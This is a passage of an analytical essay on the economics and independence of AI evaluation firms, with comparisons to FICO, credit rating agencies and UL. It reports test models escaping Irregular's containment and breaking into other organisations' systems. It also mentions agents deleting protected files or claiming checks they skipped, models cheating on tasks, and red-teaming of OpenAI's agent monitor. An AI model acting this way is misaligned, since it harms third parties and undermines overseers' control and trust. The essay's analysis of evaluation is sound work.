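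Vals AI is much smaller. It raised $40 million in August 2026 after a $5 million seed round in 2024, bringing its total to $45 million, according to Sacra's *Vals AI*. Krishnan reports that the customer base has doubled and that revenue has grown to eight times the total for 2025. He gives no dollar figure, so revenue could still be small if the company earned little in 2025. A repost of an October article by CNBC (2026) says the staff had grown from eight to roughly 30 during the year.

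According to Inc. Russia, developers pay Vals to test their models, and Krishnan compares this to a student paying the College Board to sit the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the College Board doesn't depend on any one student. It has millions of them, and they keep coming because universities ask for the result. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and each could stop paying Vals without being shut out of anything. Vals also has enterprise customers, which use it to choose models and measure their own products, and it has started an evaluation programme for US federal agencies. The SAT comparison will fit better as Vals earns more from these other customers.

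Artificial Analysis comes closest to selling to the readers of a ranking. It publishes comparisons of models' quality, price and speed for free and sells more detailed data. Artificial Analysis' *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists a subscription for small organisations at $417 a month per seat and custom prices for large ones. The company also does private benchmarking for AI developers, so companies in its rankings also pay it. Its founders say no one pays to be on the public leaderboard, and told the podcast Latent Space that "you can't pay us for better results". The company also buys access to models under accounts that developers won't recognise, so nobody can give it a specially improved version.

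Contributions in kind are harder to separate from the ranking. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index of how well AI agents find and fix software vulnerabilities. The index combines three benchmarks that are either open or contributed by partners. Its launch partners were NVIDIA, IBM, Vercel and Collinear AI. NVIDIA and IBM make AI models, so companies with an interest in how models score can help supply the tests.

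Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is closer to safety evaluation proper. It tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both used its work in their system cards. In September 2025 it announced $80 million of funding led by the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint, and TechCrunch put its valuation at $450 million. Its main known customers are the developers whose models it tests, though it doesn't publish a ranking of them. There are no confirmed public revenue figures for any commercial arm of Apollo Research.

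| Company | Who pays | Are payers also ranked or tested? | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Developers and enterprises | Yes, developers are ranked | $100 million annualised revenue (June 2026); $450 million raised; valued at $3.1 billion |
| Vals AI | Developers, enterprises, some government work | Yes, developers are ranked | Revenue eight times that of 2025, amount undisclosed; about 30 staff; $45 million raised |
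| Artificial Analysis | Subscribers, enterprises, developers | Yes, some developers are ranked | From $417 a month per seat; no confirmed revenue figure |
| Irregular | Mainly developers | Tested, but not in a public ranking | $80 million raised (September 2025) |
| Apollo Research | Developers are among its clients | Tested, but not in a public ranking | No confirmed revenue figure |

Insurers do not appear among the main payers of any of these companies. More importantly, most of the confirmed revenue comes from measuring how useful or popular models are, and very little from measuring how dangerous they are. Developers and journalists seek out METR's judgement on catastrophic risk, but donations fund its work. CNBC reports that METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, so philanthropic money is reaching this work.

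A bank that picks a poor model for reading contracts bears the loss itself, so it will pay for evaluation to avoid that. If the same model could help a stranger build a bioweapon, almost all of the harm would fall on people who are not the bank's customers or shareholders. The bank has little reason to pay to find this out, although the public would value the information highly. The investors' argument about uninformed buyers is persuasive for evaluations that buyers need, but it doesn't apply to risks that fall mainly on others.

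Commercial and safety testing overlap. An agent that deletes files it was told to leave alone, or claims to have run checks that it skipped, is a problem for the business using it and a sign of the misbehaviour that safety researchers worry about. Enterprises may well pay for such tests, and Arena and Vals are moving towards them. In August Vals announced a set of "frontier risk" benchmarks, including one on cyber capability and an index of AI's ability to improve itself. These could plausibly earn less than its law and finance benchmarks but make the company more credible with governments.

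Commercial evaluators also face competition from firms that sell more than evaluation. Sacra's *Vals AI Independent Evaluation Lab* notes that Scale AI can create a customer's data, find the experts, score the model's work and monitor it after launch, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are promoting their own evaluation tools. Sacra thinks this leaves an opening for neutral judges. But its *Design Arena conflict of interest*, about another ranking company, warns that buyers can switch quickly if they suspect that commercial ties shape the results. An evaluator can therefore lose the trust that protects it from newcomers much faster than it built that trust.

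### FICO and the mortgage rule

FICO, an analytics company, sells the best-known credit score in the United States. The score looks like the ideal precedent for a proprietary method, because FICO discloses the broad factors behind it, such as payment history and debt, but not the exact calculation.

The FICO score became standard in stages after its introduction in 1989. Lenders adopted it because it predicted missed payments more cheaply and consistently than a loan officer could. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy a large share of American mortgages, began to recommend it. They later required it for most of the loans they bought, so a lender that wanted to sell them a mortgage usually had to buy a FICO score, whatever it thought of the formula. Lenders based their prices and risk models on the score, and investors used it to compare bundles of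 mortgages.

The secret formula gave FICO limited protection from competitors because FICO doesn't own the records that go into its score. They belong to three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which launched a competing score called VantageScore in 2006. The bureaus didn't need FICO's formula because they had the data to fit their own. VantageScore spread in credit cards and free consumer apps, but for nearly two decades it could not enter the main mortgage market because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would not accept it.

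The rule changed when the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the two companies, approved VantageScore 4.0 in 2022 and announced in July 2025 that lenders could use it. FICO's share price fell on the news, even though its formula was still secret. Price competition followed that October, when FICO offered mortgage scores at $10 each, or at $4.95 plus a fee when the loan closed, and Equifax responded by offering VantageScore at $4.50.

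No one has to adopt a rival score just because it is allowed, and switching requires lenders to adjust their models and investors to learn what the new number means. Convention therefore continued to protect FICO after it lost the rule's protection, though its customers could now threaten to leave.

An AI evaluator shares FICO's main weakness. It depends on the developer for access to the model, as FICO depends on the credit bureaus for data, and the developer can also run its own tests. But FICO's product stays useful for longer. Mortgage lenders kept using decades-old versions of the score, which was tolerable because the link between missed payments and future default changes slowly. No AI benchmark has stayed informative for nearly that long.

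### Rating agencies after their rules went away

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. John Moody began publishing ratings of railway bonds in 1909 and sold them to investors in a printed manual. American bank regulators started using such ratings in their rules in the 1930s. In 1936 they barred banks from buying bonds rated speculative in the manuals, so even investors who distrusted the agencies had to take their ratings into account.

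In 1975 the SEC tied the capital that brokers must hold to ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies. It recognized Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and admitted so few others that, after several mergers, only those three remained in 2000. By then they were charging the borrowers they rated instead of investors, and borrowers paid because a bond without a rating was hard to sell.

The rating agencies' data explains their position better than their methods do, since the methods are published. Moody's has default records going back about a century, so investors can check whether highly rated bonds defaulted less often than others. A new agency can quickly copy the published method but can't produce the track record. Convention also helped the agencies, because many investment funds have written the agencies' grades into their rules about what they may buy, and changing those rules means consulting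 clients.

In 2006 Congress opened a registration process that made it easier for new rating agencies to enter the market. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the agencies had given high grades to mortgage securities that then collapsed, required federal regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules. The same three agencies still account for well over 90% of outstanding ratings, according to the SEC's annual reports, so the rules were probably not their only protection.

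This is probably the best evidence for the investors' view, because it shows that a convention can survive both a scandal and the loss of the rules behind it. But the agencies had regulatory backing for some seventy years, and it isn't clear that a convention could have become so strong without it. They also still have some of that backing outside the United States.

AI evaluators have nothing like the default records. Arena has collected 82 million votes, but they record which answers people preferred at the time, and the models they compare soon go out of use. Evaluators could build an ordinary track record on catastrophic risk only if catastrophes occurred. An evaluator could still show that its warnings about lesser failures, such as agents exceeding their permissions, came true. This may be the most valuable record an evaluation company could start to build now.

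### UL and the insurers

UL, originally Underwriters Laboratories, tests products for hazards such as fire and electric shock. The engineer William Merrill founded it in Chicago in 1894 with money from insurers, who were paying for fires caused by the new electrical wiring. Insurers are unusual funders because a lenient test costs them money, so they wanted UL to find the dangerous products. They could also favour buildings that used approved products.

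UL then wrote down what it tested for, and its standards spread. Local electrical codes began to call for equipment that a recognised laboratory had approved, inspectors looked for the UL mark, and shops hesitated to stock goods without it. Manufacturers took over the cost, paying for the original test and for repeated factory inspections afterwards. This gave UL the kind of steady income that AI evaluators might want, since every new product needs a test and every approved one needs checking for as long as it is made.

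Federal workplace rules once named only two laboratories, UL and Factory Mutual. A smaller competitor, MET Laboratories, challenged this in court, and in 1988 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration set up a programme that allowed any qualified laboratory to do the work. Competitors such as Intertek now test products against standards that UL wrote. UL kept a large business after losing its privileged place in the rules. This suggests that testing can be profitable even with open methods and several competitors, as long as someone requires the tests.

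UL has since separated writing standards from selling tests. A non-profit, UL Standards & Engagement, develops the standards, and a separate company, UL Solutions, does most of the commercial testing and certification. UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024 and had revenue of about $2.9 billion that year. The separation is incomplete because the non-profit sold the shares in the listing and kept control of the company, so it still benefits when testing is profitable. The model is still interesting for AI because competing firms could sell evaluations against a shared public standard, and none would have to keep the method secret to survive.

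### What protects an AI evaluator now

| Protection | How well it worked elsewhere | What AI evaluators have in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret formula or test | Weakly for FICO, whose data suppliers built a rival | Private test sets, which lose value as models improve |
| Long data series | Strongly for rating agencies | Many votes and scores, but little evidence linking them to later harm |
| Convention among users | Strongly for FICO and the rating agencies | A partial one, as developers cite Arena and Vals at launches |
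| Rule requiring use | Strongly for all three, until regulators opened the market | Some audit requirements, but no rule that names a particular company |

The most plausible protection AI evaluators have today is an emerging convention of citing their scores. The convention mainly covers evaluations of capability and user preference, and it depends on a few developers that could stop citing a score they dislike. A bond issuer that dropped its credit rating would pay more to borrow. A developer that drops an evaluator faces no comparable penalty yet, though one could emerge if enterprise buyers start to insist on seeing particular results before they sign a contract.

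Insurers could create such a penalty, and they would have the right incentives. They would have to cover losses caused by AI and make the cover or its price depend on a test, and customers would have to need the cover. There are early signs of each. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that emerged in 2025, combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance, and the Canadian firm Armilla assesses models and arranges cover through Lloyd's of London. Other insurers have moved in the opposite direction. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An exclusion could still help evaluators if insurers agree to waive it for systems that pass a test, but insurers that refuse to cover AI at all don't need evaluators.

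Even in a healthy insurance market, insurers would probably favour evaluations of common, small failures over evaluations of catastrophic ones. Mistakes by customer-service or coding agents are frequent and mostly small, so insurers can use claims data to learn which tests predict losses. Nobody has claims data on an AI-assisted pandemic, and the damage could exceed what any insurer or developer could pay. Insurers would cap or exclude that risk, and would then have little reason to fund a test for it.

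Tests of catastrophic risk are therefore likely to be in steady demand only if the law requires them. Illinois already requires large developers to pay for an annual audit, and several proposals would have governments license evaluators. Under such laws, an evaluator would be roughly where UL is now, one of several approved firms selling a service that somebody has to buy. That could support lasting businesses, but probably none as dominant as FICO was in mortgages. The most successful firms also might not be specialist start-ups. A consultancy such as Accenture, which Anthropic is paying directly for its embedded work, already has the staff and client relationships to sell a mandatory service, and it can afford to lose an AI developer as a customer.

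## The view that a measurement method is a weak moat

An evaluation company that relied on its method to protect its business would struggle, because competitors can legally copy most methods, tests quickly become less useful, and the biggest customers can build their own tests or buy the company. These problems make one another worse, because a company must charge high prices while a short-lived test is still useful, but easy copying keeps prices down.

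### What the law protects in a test

American law protects the wording of a test much better than the idea behind it. Copyright covers questions, task descriptions and software code from the moment someone writes them. In *Educational Testing Service v. Katzman* (1986), a federal appeals court largely upheld an order against The Princeton Review, a test-preparation company accused of copying questions from university entrance exams. The company argued that the questions were inseparable from the ideas they tested, but the court disagreed because there are many ways to test the same knowledge. By the same reasoning, a competitor can write its own questions to test that knowledge.

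Copyright generally does not protect the procedure behind a test. In the leading case, the nineteenth-century *Baker v. Selden*, Charles Selden had published a book that explained a bookkeeping system and included ruled forms for using it, and Baker sold account books with similar forms. The Supreme Court held that only a patent, not the copyright in the book, could give an exclusive right to the system. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act now denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery".

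METR, for example, calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success on a task to the logarithm of the time the task takes a person. METR can own its task descriptions and code, but anyone may follow the same steps with new tasks.

It is less clear whether an evaluator can own its scores. Copyright does not cover facts, and a plain success rate looks like a fact. However, in *CCC Information Services v. Maclean Hunter* (1994), another appeals court protected a guide's estimates of used-car prices because they reflected the editors' judgement. An evaluator that corrects its results by hand, as METR does for cheating, might have a similar claim to a whole collection of scores, though it could hardly stop anyone from repeating a single number.

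A patent can protect a procedure, but courts have made methods of measurement hard to patent. In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), Prometheus Laboratories controlled patents on a way to adjust a drug's dose by measuring the drug's byproducts in a patient's blood and comparing their level with set thresholds. The Mayo Clinic, which had been buying Prometheus's test, announced that it would use and sell its own version with somewhat different thresholds, and Prometheus sued. The Supreme Court unanimously held the patents invalid because the relation between the blood level and the right dose was a law of nature and the other steps were routine.

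In many AI evaluations, the evaluator measures something, compares it with a threshold and draws a conclusion. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that an abstract idea does not become patentable because someone carries it out on an ordinary computer, which would make most scoring rules hard to patent. An evaluator could more plausibly patent a specific technical invention, such as a better way to isolate a model during a test. But it would have to publish how the invention works, and because patents commonly take two years or more to obtain, many tests would be out of date before the patent was granted.

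Trade secret law covers methods as well as questions and has no fixed term. The secret must be valuable because others don't know it, and the owner must take reasonable steps to keep it. Protection ends once the secret becomes widely known, even if the owner can still sue whoever leaked it. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also allows reverse engineering and independent discovery, so a competitor may work out a method from its own experiments. The credit bureaus did roughly this when they built a rival to FICO's score without its formula.

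Contracts fill some of these gaps. Testing a model on the developer's computers usually means sending the questions there, so an evaluator will want the developer to promise not to keep them, train on them or copy the method. Such a promise binds only the developer that signs it, and the developer usually has more bargaining power. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, testers can't use their own work commercially. California, where many AI companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Employees who leave can't take confidential files, but they can take their skill at building tests, which may be most of the method's value.

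Trademark law protects an evaluator's name for as long as the evaluator keeps using and defending it. A rival could copy METR's procedure but could not sell the result as METR's.

### How long a test stays useful

Even a perfectly protected test would not earn money for long. In May 2025, ARC Prize reported that one of the best models of the time scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. In September 2026, OpenAI's own table included a score of 95.0%. The second figure comes from a developer rather than ARC Prize, but even if it is a little generous, the best scores rose from near zero to near perfect in 16 months. The test's useful life was shorter than that, because it is hard to tell models apart when they all score about 3% or all score about 95%.

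METR's task collection has a similar problem with its longest tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, so one success or failure changes a model's success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. Adding tasks of that length is also expensive, because timing three people on one 16-hour task takes 48 hours of skilled work.

METR estimated in January that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, the best model's horizon would become roughly 9.5 times as long in 14 months (about 3.25 doublings), so a new collection of tasks meant to last that long would have to include some about 9.5 times as long as the best model can manage at the start. GPT-5.6 Sol has a horizon of 11.3 hours by METR's standard estimate, which would mean tasks of around 107 hours, or nearly three working weeks each. This is only an extrapolation, and GPT-5.6 Sol's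 horizon is very uncertain, but it suggests that replacement tests will cost more and more to build for as long as the trend continues.

Developers can still use an old test to evaluate smaller models or to check that a new version has not become worse at something. But a test of dangerous capabilities is most valuable when a model fails it, because the failure is evidence that the model can't do the dangerous thing. Once the best models pass, the test no longer provides that evidence about them, and anyone who needs it must pay for a harder test.

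The effect on prices is easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose that a company spends $2 million on a suite of tests that stays useful for 14 months, and that it finds six buyers. Each buyer has to contribute about $333,000 over those 14 months, or about $286,000 a year, for the company to recover the cost of the suite. This leaves out the cost of running the tests, finding customers and making a profit. The required price is very sensitive to the assumptions:

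| Hypothetical case | Revenue needed per buyer per year |
|---|---|
| Six buyers, useful for 14 months | $286,000 |
| Five buyers, useful for 14 months | $343,000 |
| Three buyers, because a competitor takes the other half | $571,000 |
| Six buyers, useful for seven months | $571,000 |
| Twelve buyers, useful for 14 months | $143,000 |

A large developer could afford any of these sums, but there are few large developers. If a competitor copies the method and wins three of the company's six customers, the company has to charge the other three twice as much, just when they could switch to the competitor.

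The example also shows why a developer might prefer to buy. If it built the same suite alone, it would pay the full $2 million, compared with $333,000 as one of six buyers. An outside evaluator can spread its costs across several customers, which an in-house team can't do. The evaluator has this advantage whether or not it owns the method, but it may lose the advantage if it sells itself to one of those customers.

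### Customers that replace or buy their suppliers

Developers themselves already do most of the testing described in their system cards. Unless the law or their customers require an outside result, they can stop buying evaluations from an outside firm even if their own are not as good. An internal team also has immediate access to unreleased models and can use what it learns to improve them.

Developers have also bought companies that make evaluation tools. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications for weaknesses such as data leaks and misuse of tools. OpenAI planned to build the software into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses. Webster and D'Angelo, who founded Promptfoo in 2024, say in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the software and that the company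 had grown to 23 people. Anyone could already copy the core software for free, so OpenAI can't have been paying mainly for a secret method.

Promptfoo's founders promised to keep the software open source, continue serving customers and support models from many providers. So far they seem to have kept the first promise. The project's page, which describes Promptfoo as part of OpenAI, still offers the code under the permissive MIT licence. In June OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down its own Evals product and recommended Promptfoo instead. The licence lets rival developers keep, use and modify the copies they have. But OpenAI now decides what Promptfoo's staff work on next, and it has little commercial reason to make the software especially good at testing its competitors' models.

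Customers of two other companies fared worse. One of them, Neptune, made tools for tracking a model's progress during training. This is not safety evaluation, but developers depended on the tools in a similar way. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) reports that OpenAI had used the tools for more than a year and planned to keep them for itself. It also cites a report in The Information that the purchase price was under $400 million. Neptune (2025) gave its customers three months' notice that it would switch off the hosted service on 5 March 2026 and delete any data left there. It promised not to pass customers' data to OpenAI.

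Humanloop helped businesses manage and evaluate their AI applications. In August 2025 it told customers that its platform would close on 8 September, less than four weeks later, because the company was joining Anthropic (Humanloop, 2025). Bowden (2025), in *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team*, reports that Anthropic hired the three founders and several engineers and researchers but, according to TechCrunch, did not acquire Humanloop's assets or intellectual property. This counts against the view that a proprietary method protects an evaluation company, since Anthropic got what it wanted without the method and the product still closed.

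| Company | What it made | What happened | Service to other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanloop | Tools for managing and evaluating AI applications | Anthropic hired its founders and other staff in August 2025 | Platform closed within four weeks |
| Neptune | Tools for tracking model training | OpenAI agreed to buy it in December 2025 | Hosted service closed after three months |
| Promptfoo | Tools for testing AI applications | OpenAI agreed to buy it in March 2026 | Software remains open source and supports other developers' models |
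| Goodfire | Tools for examining how models work internally | OpenAI considered buying it in 2026, but made no deal | Goodfire remains independent |

Some accounts exaggerate the trend. LayerLens' *The Company That Builds the Agent Should Not Grade Its Homework* claims that platform companies have captured four of the six major independent evaluation vendors. But it names only two, Promptfoo and Galileo (which the networking company Cisco agreed to buy in April 2026), and elsewhere it counts four that are still independent. LayerLens sells a competing product, so it benefits if customers worry about who owns their tools.

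Customers can also leave when a rival buys into their supplier. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which mainly supplied training data, and hired Scale's chief executive. Google reportedly planned to stop using Scale, and OpenAI wound down its work with the company. Customers would probably worry even more about a rival's influence over an evaluator, whose staff see models before release.

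None of the companies in the table was in the business of publishing verdicts on whether frontier models are dangerous. The deals are therefore evidence about software tools, and only indirect evidence about evaluators like METR or Apollo Research. A developer that bought such an evaluator would get its staff and tests but destroy much of the credibility of its verdicts. This should make independent evaluators less attractive to buy than toolmakers, though a developer could still hire their staff one at a time.

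A supplier can turn down a developer's acquisition approach, as Goodfire did with OpenAI. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026 while trying to understand their own models' security breaches. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* relays the report that a senior OpenAI manager had suggested a price above $5 billion, more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. Goodfire's leaders thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. In November it became one of the evaluators working inside OpenAI.

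Goodfire's reasoning fits the invented example above, since a supplier to many developers can spread its costs among them, while a subsidiary of one developer probably can't. However, Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had already invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. The investment was very small compared with the suggested price, but a supplier's customers can gradually become its shareholders even while it remains legally independent.

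### A published method that others still rely on

The obvious reply is that evaluators never depended on secret methods, because customers and the public value a trusted name. METR is the best evidence. Any competent competitor could use its published method to produce time horizons, yet journalists compare models by METR's. When METR said that none of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol was robust, journalists wrote about what METR's numbers meant, not about whose numbers to use instead.

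Publication may even have helped METR, because a researcher who doubts a time horizon can examine the calculation and dispute a particular step, such as how to count cheating, without rejecting the whole measure. METR also has estimates for a long series of models, all made in roughly the same way. A competitor starting now would need to test many of the same models before it could estimate the trend, which would be difficult if developers have withdrawn some of the older ones.

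METR's standing doesn't depend only on time horizons. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for the first stage of its embedded evaluator programme. METR will carry out separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, both focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Neither is a time-horizon test, so OpenAI apparently values METR's people and judgement as well as the measure it is known for.

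METR's success is limited evidence about business, though. METR relies on donations rather than sales, so it has never had to stop a competitor from undercutting it. Its success shows that an evaluator can publish its method and remain the one people listen to, but not that people would pay for this or that investors would earn a return.

### Irregular after the intrusions

In May 2026, Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities, failed to contain models during its tests, and they gained access to the real internet and broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed incidents between the end of July and mid-September. In its disclosure, covered in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026), Meta attributed its case to a misconfiguration at Irregular. Google, the last to disclose, confirmed that its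 Gemini model had entered three companies' systems.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces these disclosures to a single issue in one test scenario and says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that this makes the story about managing a supplier rather than about four developers losing control of their models. That is a fair point, but it makes Irregular look worse, because a single mistake there affected four of the world's leading developers.

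Irregular accepts only part of the blame. Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* reports that Omer Nevo, its chief technology officer, attributed one case at Anthropic to a combination of Irregular's environment and instructions from Anthropic that Irregular could not see. Dan Lahav, the chief executive, was more direct in November, blaming human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a release. That speed makes it useful to developers, but it may also have made the mistake more likely.

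There is no public sign that Irregular lost any customers over the incident, although some would be expected to leave if reputation were what kept them loyal. Nevo told Globes that Irregular had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had become stronger, but this is the company's own claim, made before Google's case became public. In August he had told Calcalist (*We still have a lot to improve*) that Irregular was still working with all the companies "to understand what happened", which could describe a joint investigation rather than new business. The customers' own statements are better evidence. When OpenAI described the incident, it still called Irregular one of its external testing partners and said it wanted independent labs to be able to continue this kind of work safely.

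Investors do not seem to have been put off either. On 23 September, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reported that Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading a new funding round at more than three times the $450 million valuation reported a year earlier. The round was not final, Globes did not name its sources, and Irregular did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Thrive is also a major investor in OpenAI, so if the deal goes through, one of Irregular's owners will have a financial interest in a developer whose models Irregular tests.

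The Record noted that Irregular's report gave no total number of incidents, and quoted Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who saw "a lot of marketing spin in there". In its report, Irregular promised a public paper on best practices. It also said it was setting up an internal team to challenge its own security assumptions and expanding its manual review of what models do during tests.

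The criticism did little visible damage to the business, for several possible reasons. Only a few months have passed, and customers may yet leave when their contracts end. Developers may also have concluded that Irregular's measurements were sound even though its containment had failed. Or they may have had few alternatives, since not many firms can build realistic cyberattack scenarios and run them on unreleased models within three days. In that case, Irregular's protection comes from staff with scarce skills and existing access to developers, and would weaken as more firms learned to do the same work.

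The accounting firm Arthur Andersen depended more on public trust than Irregular does. In 2002, prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice over its audit of the energy company Enron, and most of its American clients left within months. Those clients had been paying partly for a signature that investors would believe, so its audits were worth much less to them once investors stopped trusting the firm. Irregular's customers mainly want to know what their own models can do, and they can judge the quality of its work themselves. An evaluator in that position can survive a lot of public criticism as long as a few developers remain satisfied. One that sold its findings to insurers or regulators would have a much stronger commercial reason to care whether outsiders trusted it.

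## Who should pay for evaluation

An evaluator that depends on fees from a few developers has little commercial reason to care what anyone else thinks of its work. Some people conclude that evaluators should take no money from developers. Others think developers should pay but not choose who tests them.

Much of the paid work today follows neither idea. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, turns down other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluations. It wants evaluation to grow into an industry like older, larger ones, in which evaluators earn a fair fee, but it presents this as an interim arrangement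 until other mechanisms look promising. These rules deal well with bribes and shareholdings, but they can't stop a dissatisfied developer from hiring a different evaluator next time.

### Taking no money from developers

METR is the best-known evaluator that refuses developers' money. It also says it cannot accept donations made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. The ban on employees' donations appears fairly new. In an undated fundraising post, METR was still open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts stayed below half of its funding. That limit would have allowed METR to get 40% of its income from the staff of companies it tests. An evaluator funded that way would find it hard to convince anyone that it was independent of those companies, so METR was right to tighten the rule.

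METR does accept free model access from developers, including a significant number of tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Several developers provide this access even when METR isn't evaluating their models. In the fundraising post, METR named this access as one of its conflicting incentives. If a developer withdrew the tokens after an unfavorable report, METR's work would slow, but it could still pay its staff. METR could buy the tokens instead, but its donors' money would then go to the developers.

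There is a strong case for refusing payment from developers. The rule is simple, and readers don't have to judge whether a particular fee was large enough to matter. An evaluator with its own money can turn down a developer that demands unreasonable terms. It can also study questions that no developer would pay to have answered. METR's *Why donate?* lists one donation-supported study that companies selling AI coding tools had little reason to commission, a randomised trial which found that experienced open-source programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

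Large developers still work with METR even though it refuses payment from them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside a company start operating outside its control. In October 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research reported finding new vulnerabilities during three weeks spent attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. This is some evidence that developers will give access to critics they don't pay. But a developer generally wants to know about holes in its own monitoring, so this is weaker evidence of what would happen if METR's findings threatened a release.

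Uma Kalkar, Rumman Chowdhury and colleagues point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that unpaid outside evaluations still happen only when the developer opts in, and donated money will not change that.

### Donors, salaries and a shared outlook

Donations can pay for a lot of evaluation. METR received $13.6 million in 2024 and recently secured $71 million in commitments. The commitments may cover several years, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but METR clearly has much more funding than it did. It plans to spend the money on measuring autonomous capabilities, tracking whether AI is improving itself, testing monitoring systems, assessing risks and investigating incidents.

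Its main difficulty has been hiring. The people who can check a developer's safety arguments could usually work for the developer, and METR said that fundraising limited its recruitment to some degree because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. METR's *Careers* page now advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs. But a non-profit can't offer shares, which at a fast-growing AI company may be worth far more than the salary. Donors therefore have to keep up with pay in an industry much richer than they are.

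A charity can also depend on one donor as heavily as a company depends on one customer. METR tries to avoid this. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations, and funds that pool gifts from many people. Epoch AI relies more on a single donor. Its *Funders* page records $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is more than METR's total contributions for 2024. If Coefficient changed its priorities, Epoch might suffer more than a commercial evaluator that lost one of five developers as a customer.

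Donors can also have interests in AI companies. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn is well known for warning about the dangers of AI, and there is no sign that his investment has affected METR's work. But METR's ban covers developers' employees, not their investors or former staff. This gap will matter more as AI companies become more valuable, because people who made their money from those companies are likely to be among the largest donors to AI safety.

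An evaluator with no financial ties to developers may still share their assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues cite Miranda Bogen and co-authors at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff. The two groups know each other and often think alike about the risks of AI, which could make evaluators too trusting. Donations could also make them too suspicious, since people who give money to prevent a catastrophe presumably want to hear evidence that one is coming.

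METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" level, which suggests that METR doesn't simply confirm such donors' fears. A shared outlook probably influences which risks get attention more than it influences individual findings. People who worry most about losing control of AI may test for it honestly and still leave privacy or discrimination to someone else. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to cover these everyday harms too. They may be right, but two of them work for Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that would gain from a wider market.

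### Taxpayers

Governments can fund evaluation instead of donors. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models with public money and needs no fees from developers. Taxpayers also support METR, which lists the institute among its funders and has a small contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. The advantages of public funding are that everyone a dangerous model might harm contributes to the cost, the evaluator has no customer to please, and a government can pass a law if a developer refuses to cooperate.

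Governments have their own reasons to please AI companies. In 2025 the British government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services while its own institute was testing both companies' models. The OpenAI agreement also covered possible investment in British AI infrastructure. In the same year, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more emphasis on American competitiveness. None of this shows that anyone changed a test result. But ministers can quickly redirect an institute whose budget they control, and a developer with no influence over its evaluator may still influence those ministers.

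Pay is a problem for government evaluators too, because civil service salaries are even harder to raise than a charity's. Kalkar and colleagues give salary caps, funding restrictions and political shifts as reasons it may be wise to keep even the body that oversees evaluators somewhat independent of government.

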